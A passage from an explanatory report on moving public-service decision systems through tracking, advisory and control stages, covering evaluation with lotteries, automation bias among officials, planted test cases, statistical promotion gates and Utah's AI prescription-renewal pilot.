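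The estimate can be trusted only if every household had some chance of receiving the decision that the new rule would make. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that this assumption is rarely reasonable in practice, because people make the same decision every time in cases that look easy to them. In the invented fund, the 7,600 households classed as clear refusals had no chance of a grant, so the method cannot estimate what would happen if they received one.

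The analyst must also know how likely each household was to receive a grant, or be able to work this out from recorded facts. That isn't possible if an official phones a landlord, learns that an eviction is imminent and approves the grant without recording why. Funded households would then look unusually prone to eviction, and the grant would appear less useful than it is. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden causes leads to misleading evaluations. Where officials know more than the algorithm does, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only a range of possible results, not a single figure.

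Another condition, D'Amour explains, is that a household's outcome must depend only on the decision made about that household, not on decisions about others or on whether a person or a machine decided. This could fail if a family refused funding moves in with relatives who received it, and the landlord then evicts both.

For the fund's 800 borderline households, the lottery meets the first two conditions. Each household has a 50% chance of a grant, and nothing an official knows can affect the draw. In the invented tracking year, the system stores its own choice of 400 households before the draw. The draw then happens to fund exactly half of the 400 households the system chose and exactly half of the 400 it didn't.

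| Invented group | Lost their homes with a grant | Lost their homes without a grant | Reduction due to the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 households the system would choose | 30 of 200 (15%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 20 percentage points |
| The other 400 households | 16 of 200 (8%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 10 percentage points |

Funding the system's 400 choices would have prevented about 80 evictions (20% of 400). The lottery gave 200 grants to each group and so prevented about 60 (20% of 200 plus 10% of 200). The formula gives the same difference of 20 evictions. The lottery matched the system's choice for the 200 chosen households that won a grant and the 200 unchosen households that did not. These households had 30 + 36 = 66 evictions. Dividing by 0.5 gives 132 among all 800 households, or 16.5%, compared with 152, or 19%, under the lottery.

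The gain comes entirely from the grant working better for the households the system chose, not from those households being about twice as likely to lose their homes without a grant (35% against 18%). If the grant had reduced evictions by 10 points in both groups, the difference in risk could have been just as large, but the system's choice would have prevented no more evictions than drawing lots. Without the lottery, the city would have seen the difference in risk but could not have measured the difference in the grant's effect.

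The reduction of 20 evictions is also a net figure. Among the households the system would choose, evictions would fall from 100 to 60. Among the rest, which would lose their chance of a grant, evictions would rise from 52 to 72. Whether the decrease justifies the increase depends on the city's goal for the fund.

A single year's result could also be luck. The estimated difference between the two effects is 10 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

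1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/200 + 0.35 × 0.65/200 + 0.08 × 0.92/200 + 0.18 × 0.82/200) ≈ 10.5 points

The interval therefore runs from about −0.5 to 20.5 points. Using the system instead of the lottery moves 200 grants from one group to the other, so the interval corresponds to a range from 1 extra eviction to 41 fewer. The system probably does better than chance, but this is not yet proven. A second year with identical results would narrow the interval to about 2.6 to 17.4 points, which excludes zero. The city can collect a second year of data only if it keeps the lottery running. The gate sets how sure the city should be before promoting the system.

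The city can use the same records to test simpler rules at no extra cost. For example, it could identify the 400 households with the earliest court dates and apply the formula to that rule. If the result were also about 132 evictions, the system would have done no better than sorting households by court date.

Many funds have no lottery, and creating one means turning away people who would otherwise have received help. Vajiac and colleagues worried about this when planning their trial, and considered using chance differences in timing instead. They cite a Chicago programme that sometimes ran out of money. People who happened to call when funds were available were 76% less likely to become homeless in the next six months than people who called when there were none. The invented city doesn't have this problem because it already runs a lottery.

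Even a precise estimate describes only what happens when nobody acts on the system's output. Behaviour may change once the system has any influence, because applicants can learn which answers score well and officials can start to rely on it. *DEPLOYR* holds that the ultimate test of a medical model is what happens when it is put into use. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), which sets out a staged plan for hospitals, similarly does not accept a successful silent run as sufficient reason to switch a system on.

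### Tracking people who gain nothing from it

Hospitals usually treat silent trials as low-risk. A research office at Singapore General Hospital decided the chatbot trial needed no ethics approval because it was a quality assessment. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that NHS managers could approve a silent trial as a "service evaluation" because it didn't change patients' care and used anonymised data. US ethics boards typically give such studies a faster review but still require checks for bias across patient groups, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*.

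At this stage the system can intrude on people's privacy, though it cannot harm anyone through a decision. Allegheny County's model combined eviction records with histories of mental health crises, emergency hospital visits and contact with child welfare services for every tenant facing eviction, including those who had never asked the county for help. A list of the 100 people most likely to become homeless is new and sensitive information, which a landlord could use to turn them away. The people on it bear that risk during the trial, while any benefit goes mostly to later applicants. Vajiac and colleagues acknowledged the privacy problem and were consulting affected groups before going further.

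Asking every applicant for consent may not give them a free choice, because someone facing eviction may worry that saying no will count against them. The households that decline may also differ from those that agree, which would make the results less representative. Under the GDPR, a public body can often rely on its public duties instead of consent, but it must still tell people how it uses their data and collect no more than it needs. The invented city could explain the trial on the application form, let households opt out with no effect on their application, and report how many do so.

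Public attitudes to this stage are uncertain. In the kidney study, 68% of the 44 families who answered a questionnaire supported using AI in their child's care. The survey was small and unvalidated, and it was about a tool that would help their own doctor, so it is weak evidence of how rent applicants would feel about silent recording.

The fund has to connect a recommendation made in January with an eviction in August, so anonymising the data from the start, as in the X-ray trial, would not work. The city can instead replace names with codes, give the key to someone outside both the research team and the deciding team, and delete the key on a fixed date.

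The hardest ethical question concerns people whom the system correctly identifies and nobody helps. In Allegheny County, 17 of the 100 people listed neither asked for assistance nor received it, and then used homelessness services within the year. The county could defend not acting because it did not yet know whether the list was accurate, and 78 of the 100 did not use those services. A second year of tracking without acting would be harder to defend, because there would be better reason to expect similar people to need those services. The city should set an end date for the tracking stage and decide then whether to move the system to the next stage, change it or stop.

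Some mistakes must be corrected before the end date. For example, the research team may notice that the fund has misplaced an application from a family due to be evicted the next morning. The city should name someone in advance to correct such mistakes at once and mark the cases so that analysts can count them separately. These corrections make the comparison slightly less clean, but without them the team would knowingly let a preventable eviction go ahead to protect the data.

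## Stage two: recommendations that officials may reject

The advisory stage protects applicants only if officials reject bad recommendations and accept good ones. Automation bias can lead them to accept bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. They may also ignore useful advice, often because they have seen the system make a mistake, which is known as algorithm aversion.

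### How often officials resist wrong advice

Poland's labour offices are the best-known case of officials who hardly ever objected. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, describes the computer-based tool that the offices used from 2014 to 2019 to measure how employable each person was and to decide what help to offer. An official interviewed the person at a computer, and an algorithm chose one of three profiles. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, the questions looked open but allowed only fixed answers, including 22 possible "main obstacles" to finding work. The algorithm put 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

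Officials could change a profile, but they reportedly did so in well under 1% of cases. The low rate could mean that they approved the results without checking them, as is often claimed, or that the tool was nearly always right. The way the tool worked gives better grounds for suspecting unchecked approval, because an interview reduced to fixed answers probably misplaced more than one person in a hundred, and few of these mistakes would have come to light later. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that studied statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed staff and unemployed people, called for such a right.

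Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were much more willing to disagree. They decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. It labelled calls "mandatory" if they had the highest predicted risk of a child being removed from home, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close those calls without an investigation. A software fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined how screeners handled 11,802 calls from before and after the tool arrived.

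The tool changed which calls the screeners investigated, though the overall share stayed at about 45%. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also resisted many of the scoring errors. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they investigated almost 60% of calls, compared with about 30% of other calls in that range. More than half of the families investigated despite a wrongly low score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range, so the screeners were apparently responding to real need.

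They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labeled mandatory and 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. Some of the mislabeled calls may have warranted investigation for other reasons, but the nine-point difference is modest. The study also could not assign errors at random, so the calls with wrong scores may have differed in other ways.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well partly because they could still consult the original records, which were correct where the tool had misread them. The screeners had also heard the call and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether staff hired later would do as well, which is part of the wider worry that people will lose skills over time.

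The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* describes a scheme in which HMRC, the UK's tax authority, used airline travel data, rather than an AI recommendation, to find Child Benefit claimants who might have left the country. A pilot in 2024 included an early check against a second source, payroll records, but HMRC dropped this check from the rollout in August 2025. By October, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. More than 8,000 eligible people lost their payments without warning during the rollout, and HMRC brought the check back. Officials in the invented fund likewise need the tenancy papers and the applicant's own letter, because they can't catch an error in a summary if they have nothing to check it against.

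### Following advice for some people and not others

Officials may also show selective adherence, which means following a recommendation more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. The final decisions may then be unfair even if the system's recommendations are fair.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. They tested for automation bias, meaning that people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, and for a tendency to follow advice more often when it matches a stereotype. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts, with a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first experiment, with 605 participants, found no sign of automation bias. The second, with 904, also found none, but participants followed advice more often when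 it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect.

The researchers suggest that the civil servants were wary because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud, based partly on a discriminatory algorithm. If so, the result may not last. The comparison with a human expert also limits what the experiments can show about automation bias, since people could rely too much on both.

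Evidence on whether officials override recommendations more often for some groups is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's (2019) study of bail in Kentucky, which found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. In their own data from Allegheny County, they found no comparable pattern by race or by neighbourhood poverty. The invented city should therefore count overrides separately for each group it named in advance. If officials overturn recommended refusals for 4% of applicants with well-written letters but only 1% of the others, the city needs to find out whether the facts justify the difference.

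### Whether people and AI decide better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them usually helped when people were better than the AI, and usually made the results worse when the AI was better. Combinations did worse than the better of the two in tasks that involved making decisions, but their results were much better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

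In a rare experiment on real court cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers decided at random whether the judge at a defendant's first hearing would receive a risk assessment based on the defendant's age and criminal history. The two sets of cases were otherwise alike, so any systematic difference in the decisions came from the assessment. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the assessment had little overall effect on either the judge's decisions or what defendants did afterwards.

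Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same trial to test whether the decisions were right. For example, they counted cash bail as correct if the defendant would otherwise have committed a new offence or missed court, and as a mistake if not. The assessment did not make the judge more accurate, and following it automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge made. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, an algorithm did far better than judges. The Dane County tool was much simpler, so the results don't contradict each other, but a city can't assume that its own system will perform as well as the simulated one.

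Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed predate today's language models. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) tested a newer arrangement with 70 clinicians who diagnosed written cases. The AI and the clinician each gave an opinion, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 82% to 85% with this help and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores. Better design may therefore reduce the loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found, but this trial provides no evidence that clinicians improved on the AI's accuracy.

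Another trial suggests that training is not enough to stop people from accepting an AI's plausible mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others. The trial was small, though, and had no group without advice.

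These results concern accuracy, which is only one reason to keep officials in charge. An official can also hear an applicant out, notice that a rule has produced an absurd result, and answer for the decision. But a city that keeps officials for those reasons shouldn't claim they reduce errors unless it has measured whether they do.

### Designing the advice

The city must decide whether officials see the recommendation before or after they record their own view. If they see it first, they may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. If they record their own view first, the city learns which decisions the advice changed, but the work takes longer and officials may defend their first answer out of pride. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs which made people think before accepting advice, such as asking for their own answer first, reduced reliance on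 wrong advice, though people liked these designs less. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to accuracy. The best argument for asking officials first is therefore the record it creates, and the city can get much of that benefit by asking them first on a random fifth of applications.

The system could present its advice as a score, a ranked list or a label. With a score, officials decide how much risk is enough, but the number can look more precise than it is. A ranked list shows who would lose a place if someone else moved up, which suits a fund with a fixed number of grants. But it encourages officials to study the top and skim the rest, and a line drawn after the 1,600th name is a recommendation to refuse everyone below it. For the invented fund, a plain label (clear award, borderline or clear refusal) would probably work best, alongside the facts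 behind it and links to the documents. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that such a summary might have helped the screeners discover the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

Many organisations ask officials to explain only their overrides. This makes agreeing quicker, so officials will be tempted to agree at the end of a long day. Requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides, as Allegheny County did, adds to the effort of disagreeing. Asking for reasons in every case treats both choices equally, but after a few hundred files officials will start to paste in the same sentence. A reasonable compromise is to ask for one specific fact from the file that supports the decision, whether the official accepts or rejects the recommendation, and to have a colleague check a random sample. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found people show less automation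 bias when they have to account for their decisions.

Time per case may matter more than any of this, since the same literature links time pressure to overreliance. Suppose that reading a file properly takes 15 minutes in the invented fund, or 2,500 hours a year for 10,000 applications. If officials spend two minutes on each, the total falls to about 330 hours, and the city could cut most of the posts. But it can save that much only if officials don't read the files properly. The city should set the time for each type of case before it works out the savings. It should also record whether officials open the documents, because they may leave a file on screen without reading it.

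### A current trial in the UK benefits system

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, its staff should review. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether a claimant is receiving too much or too little, and whether there may be fraud. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency*, DWP says that its staff will always decide the selected cases and that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential.

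A review can be a burden even if it changes nothing. Only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, according to research by the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School, reported by IBTimes UK. If the model's selections go straight into the queue, the model is in the control stage for choosing who bears that burden, although staff decide everything that follows. It is in the advisory stage if an official approves each selection.

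To learn whether the model helps, DWP needs to compare the claims it selects with claims drawn at random over the same period. Tech Monitor's *DWP's fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* (2023) reports that an MP raised this point about an earlier phase of the review programme. The reviews were then finding errors in 30% of claims, the same share as random sampling. The official in charge replied that AI could achieve a higher rate.

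Public answers have so far been of limited use. An MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals staff upheld, and how the results differed between groups. DWP replied on 22 October 2026 that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This could be true even if a model selects claims for review, because a review is not necessarily a fraud investigation. The reply gave no figures for referrals or differences between groups.

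An older DWP model shows how to gather better evidence. It looks for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* explains that staff review requests the model rates high-risk, mixed with some chosen at random. In 2024–25, the model was about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud. Deference to the model is unlikely to explain the difference, because staff see no risk score and do not know which requests the model referred.

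It is less clear that staff were right. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, counts a referral as correct if a member of staff then refuses the payment. As in the tracking stage, agreement with staff is a weak standard, because the model learned from the outcomes of past requests and may repeat old mistakes. The blind reviews did show that the model referred people in some age groups more often than the comparison group, although staff confirmed fewer of those referrals, and DWP decided to retrain it. In July 2026 the department sent MPs a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness, so the figures for 2024–25 may be out of date.

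DWP says that the model makes no automated decisions, but requests that raise no concerns can be approved automatically, so those payments go out without a human decision. This is good for the applicants, and the risk of a mistake falls on public funds. The invented city could not copy the arrangement as easily, because it has a fixed number of grants.

### What a high agreement rate can hide

Suppose officials in the invented fund agree with the system 99.9% of the time. The advice may be excellent, or the officials may have stopped checking it. The table shows three possible years, each with 10,000 applications, in which officials never override a correct recommendation.

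| Invented year | Wrong recommendations | Errors officials catch | Wrong decisions that remain | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system, attentive officials | 500 (5%) | 200 (40%) | 300 (3%) | 98% |
| Better system, little checking | 100 (1%) | 10 (10%) | 90 (0.9%) | 99.9% |
| Weaker system, almost no checking | 500 (5%) | 10 (2%) | 490 (4.9%) | 99.9% |

Agreement is the same in the last two years, but one has more than five times as many wrong decisions as the other. A target for agreement would therefore reward the worst result as much as the best. A target for overrides would favour the first year over the second, even though the second has less than a third as many wrong decisions.

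The second year is the best of the three even though officials have nearly stopped checking, but it is fragile. If a fault raised the share of wrong recommendations from 1% to 5% and officials still caught one in ten, 450 wrong decisions would remain instead of 90. The agreement rate would fall only from 99.9% to 99.5%, which few managers would notice. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found evidence that good advice can itself reduce attention. In his experiment with 181 recruiters, those given higher-quality AI advice put in less effort and assessed job applications less accurately than those given lower-quality advice.

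Officials also override correct recommendations, which the table leaves out. The full calculation is

share of wrong decisions = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that officials catch, and w is the share of correct recommendations that they override. Checking reduces errors only if w is smaller than ec ÷ (1 − e). For the attentive officials in the first year, this limit is about 2.1%. In the second year it is about 0.1%, so the officials add more errors than they remove if they override more than about one correct recommendation in a thousand. This helps explain why adding people to a more accurate system so often made results worse in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

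### Withholding advice and planting errors

To find out how much the advice influences officials, the city can withhold it at random. In the invented fund, the system still stores a recommendation for every application, but officials decide 1,000 of the 10,000 without seeing it. Suppose their decisions match the stored recommendation in 92% of those cases, compared with 99% when they see it. Showing the advice raises agreement by 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. If agreement were 99% in both groups, the high rate would not be a sign of deference, because officials would reach the same decisions without the advice.

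This helps the city judge how strongly its officials draw on the system, which matters under the EU court's SCHUFA ruling, but it doesn't measure accuracy. For that, the city needs to repeat the blind review from the tracking stage, this time including cases where the official and the system agreed, since both can make the same mistake. Deciding the unaided cases also keeps officials in practice.

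The comparison becomes less reliable over time, because officials who have seen thousands of recommendations can guess what the system would have advised. The city may therefore underestimate the system's influence. Applicants whose files are decided without advice lose little as long as nobody has shown that the advice improves decisions. If the advice proves to help applicants substantially, the city should withhold it less often.

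Planting errors measures how often officials notice mistakes. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The invented city could write 200 fictitious applications with wrong recommendations and mix them with the real ones over the year. If officials caught 80 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 50 hours of officials' time. The city should also add some fictitious applications with correct recommendations. These would measure how often officials wrongly override the system, and officials who spot a test couldn't assume the advice is wrong.

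The planted errors should resemble the ones the system made in the tracking stage. Officials will easily catch an income with an extra zero, but the system's real errors may involve tenants who sublet or letters in a second language. Even with realistic errors, the test will probably overstate somewhat how many real errors officials catch. If 1% of real recommendations are wrong, adding 200 planted errors raises the share of wrong recommendations officials see to about 3%, and people tend to notice errors more when they are more common. For the same reason, the tests may improve officials' checking, which is a benefit even though it complicates the measurement.

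Officials should know that the fund uses test cases, but not which applications are fictitious. Managers should use the results to adjust workloads and screens before they blame individuals. The software must remove every fictitious application before the city counts its clear awards. Otherwise, each one that an official approves would take a grant from a real household.

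## Deciding when to move up a stage

By the end of the advisory stage, the invented city knows how often the system is wrong and how often officials notice. The lottery also gives it an estimate of how many evictions the system's choices would prevent. It still needs a gate, which is a rule for deciding from these figures whether to move up a stage.

The lottery result shows why the city should write the gate before it sees any figures. The 95% interval for the difference in the grant's effect, about −0.5 to 20.5 percentage points, allows for error in both directions. If the city asks only whether the system beats the lottery, it can put the whole 5% risk on one side, which raises the lower limit to about 1.2 points. The same data therefore fail a two-sided test but pass a one-sided test. Statisticians could defend either test, but a manager who chooses after seeing the results can pick the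 one that gives the answer she wants.

### What the system has to match or beat

The natural baseline is the error rate of the people who do the work now, measured on the same cases. Suppose experienced officials recheck 1,000 applications for completeness in a blind review and find nine cases where only the clerk was wrong and four where only the system was wrong. The system's error rate is 0.5 percentage points lower in this sample, but if the two were equally accurate, a split at least this favourable to the system would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

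The city can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the system is at most about 0.1 percentage points worse than its clerks, but not that it is better. The city has to specify which of these claims the gate requires and, if matching the clerks is enough, how much worse still counts as a match. Matching may be enough for completeness checks, where the system saves time and an error does little harm. For refusals, the city might reasonably require an improvement before taking the decision away from an official who can be held accountable for it.

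### How many errors the city can accept

If the current process is poor or an error would be very harmful, the city needs an absolute limit as well as a baseline. It can work out this limit from the number of errors it would accept in a year.

| Decision in the invented fund | Harm from one error | Errors a year the city would accept | Limit on the error rate | Error-free cases needed to show it |
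|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness checks (10,000 a year) | A few days' delay | 100 | 1% | 299 |
| Clear awards (1,600 a year) | One grant lost to the lottery | 8 | 0.5% | 598 |
| Clear refusals (7,600 a year) | Possibly a home | 8 | About 0.1% | About 3,000 |

How many errors to accept is a value judgement, so the city council or another body that answers to the public should make it. A very strict limit can do harm. Suppose officials now wrongly refuse 1% of these households, or 76 a year. A 0.1% limit would keep out a system that wrongly refused only 30, so 46 more households would be wrongly refused each year than if the system were used. The city may still have a good reason for the strict limit. For example, a fault in a system can affect every similar file in the same week, whereas officials tend to make different mistakes. But the council should know how many more households are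 likely to be wrongly refused because of the limit it sets.

The gate between the tracking and advisory stages can in principle be looser, because officials can still catch errors. If they catch 40% of errors and never override good advice, a 1% limit on wrong decisions allows about 1.7% of recommendations to be wrong. If they catch only 10%, it allows 1.1%. The city can't measure the catch rate until officials start receiving advice, so it should set the first gate assuming they catch almost no errors.

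### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system makes errors at a constant rate p, and an error in one case does not make an error in another more likely. The probability that it makes no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 250 cases without an error, the bound is 1.2%, so the system could still wrongly refuse about 90 of the 7,600 households the fund refuses each year.

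Any errors raise the bound quickly. Three errors in 250 cases is an observed rate of 1.2%, but it is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3.1%. The next table gives the number of cases needed to show that the error rate is below a given limit.

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,700 |
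| 2 | 628 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | 773 | About 7,800 |
| 4 | 913 | About 9,200 |

The top row needs the fewest cases, but a gate that allows no errors will also reject many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 cases. If the gate allows three errors in about 7,800 cases, the system's chance of passing rises to about 45%. At 15 minutes a file, one official would need 750 hours to check 3,000 refusals and nearly 2,000 hours to check 7,800.

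The bound also depends on conditions that may not hold. If reviewers miss half of the errors, a record that looks clean over 250 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 2.4%. If many of the 250 applications came through the same housing charity on the same form, the system is likely to get them right or wrong together, so the effective sample is much smaller than 250. The bound applies only to the version and kind of cases tested, so a later change to the system can invalidate the record.

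### Testing small groups

An overall pass can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose the 1,000 rechecked applications include 25 from people who applied in a second language, and the system made no errors among them. The upper bound on that group's error rate is still 11%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the city needs 299 cases from that group without an error, the same number it would need for all applicants together.

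It can collect them by checking every application from the group instead of a random sample. If the group is too small even for that, the gate can use an alarm that is triggered by two or more errors in 25 cases. At a true error rate of 1%, this would happen less than 3% of the time, so an alarm is a good reason to hold the system back. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the error rate is low, because a group with a true rate of 10% would still have no more than one error in 25 cases about 27% of the time.

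The city could move the system up a stage only for groups for which it has enough evidence, and have officials keep deciding the other groups' applications. This protects small groups from an untested system, but their applications may take longer. The groups with too little evidence will also often be those that already find the process hardest. The city should therefore compare waiting times as well as errors.

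### Early looks and second attempts

A manager who checks the results every Friday and promotes the system as soon as the bound drops below the limit is running many tests, though she thinks she is running one. This makes her more likely to promote a system that should not pass. Suppose a system's true error rate is exactly 1% and the gate's limit is also 1%, so the system should not pass. Each row of the table above, used alone, gives it a 5% chance of passing. But someone who checks after every case can pass it at 299 cases if it has made no errors, at 473 if it has made one, and so on. The chance that it has passed by the 913th case is about 12%.

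Letting a supplier announce a repair and restart the count after each error is worse, because even a system that never improves will eventually produce 299 clean cases in a row. With a true error rate of 1%, this takes about 1,900 cases on average. A second attempt is acceptable if the city plans for it in advance. The city could allow each attempt half of the 5% risk, which raises the requirement from 299 clean cases to 368.

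The simplest safeguard is to fix the sample size and allow no promotion before the end. A sequential test is an alternative that permits constant checking. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, the city names a good error rate and an unacceptable one, then calculates how much more probable the results are under the good rate. With 0.2% as the good rate and 1% as the unacceptable one, after c correct cases and e errors:

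evidence ratio = (0.998 ÷ 0.99)^c × (0.002 ÷ 0.01)^e

The system passes when the ratio reaches 20. A system with a 1% error rate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever passing, however often anyone checks the ratio. A system that makes no errors passes after 373 cases. Each error divides the ratio by five, and the system needs 200 more correct cases to recover. The city can also end the trial when the ratio falls to one tenth, which would happen after two errors in the first 115 cases. A system with a 0.2% error rate has at most a 10% chance of failing this way.

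Very good systems can pass the sequential test quickly, but mediocre ones have to wait. The system with four errors in 1,000 completeness checks meets a 1% limit under a fixed plan, which needs 913 cases, but it would need 1,173 correct cases under the sequential test. The city should also set a maximum length for the test, after which a system that hasn't passed stays at its current stage. None of these rules should delay stopping the system because it is harming people.

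### Who applies the gate

The supplier usually wants the system to move up a stage, and so may a manager who has already budgeted for the savings. The city should give the decision to someone with neither interest, such as its auditor or a panel that includes applicants' representatives. Whoever decides needs the individual case records, because a percentage from the supplier doesn't show how many cases there were or what counted as an error. The reviewers who decide which cases are errors should also work for the city, or at least not for the supplier.

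The decider should be free to hold back a system that has passed, perhaps because too few staff are available to supervise the next stage, but not to promote one that has failed. If the gate turns out to be badly designed, the city can write a new one and collect new cases, but it shouldn't change the old one to fit results it has already seen.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In a current pilot in Utah, an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions under supervision that can be reduced in stages. The state has published the agreement and much of the correspondence about it. Like the city, Utah has to decide when to reduce supervision of a system that makes consequential decisions. Utah's system does not divide a scarce good, though, since one patient's renewal takes nothing from another.

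Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of certain rules so that companies can test AI products. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms for one such test. For 12 months, the AI system may renew medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

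A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then approves the renewal or escalates the request to a physician.

Published accounts differ on how much physicians review. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, relaying a Politico report) describes human review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, after which the system acts alone. *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (Mondaq) also gives 250 per class, but followed by random checks of about 10%. *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) places the 10% sample in the second phase. Part 3C of Schedule B of the agreement, which sets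 out the review process, settles both points.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Equivalent stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 in total | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Advisory |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Control |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Control |

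Whether the requirement is 250 patients in total or 250 prescriptions per class matters a great deal, because the agreement's list covers at least nine classes of medicine, from vitamin C to blood thinners such as apixaban. If the 250 patients were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28, and a class with no errors found could still have an error rate as high as about 10%. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class would lower that limit to 1.2%, but would take 2,250 reviews. A single count for the whole list is hard to justify, since an error with a blood thinner can do far more harm than one with a vitamin.

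The agreement lists what physicians and the company should measure in phase one: how many requests the system approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy. It sets no pass mark for any of these. The approval rate is also a poor test of safety, because a system that approves requests too readily would score well on it. The move to the next phase depends on the number of patients, and the agreement does not name anyone to decide whether the system has passed.

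Even perfect results would leave a good deal of uncertainty about the error rate. After 250 patients without an error, the upper bound on that rate is 1.2%, and after all 1,250 in the first two phases it is about 0.24%. In phase three, reviewing 3,000 cases would take 30,000 renewals, because only one in ten is reviewed.

The pilot also began without a tracking stage. In its proposal, Doctronic relied partly on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term medicine.

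### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its main medical argument was that every renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without this, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

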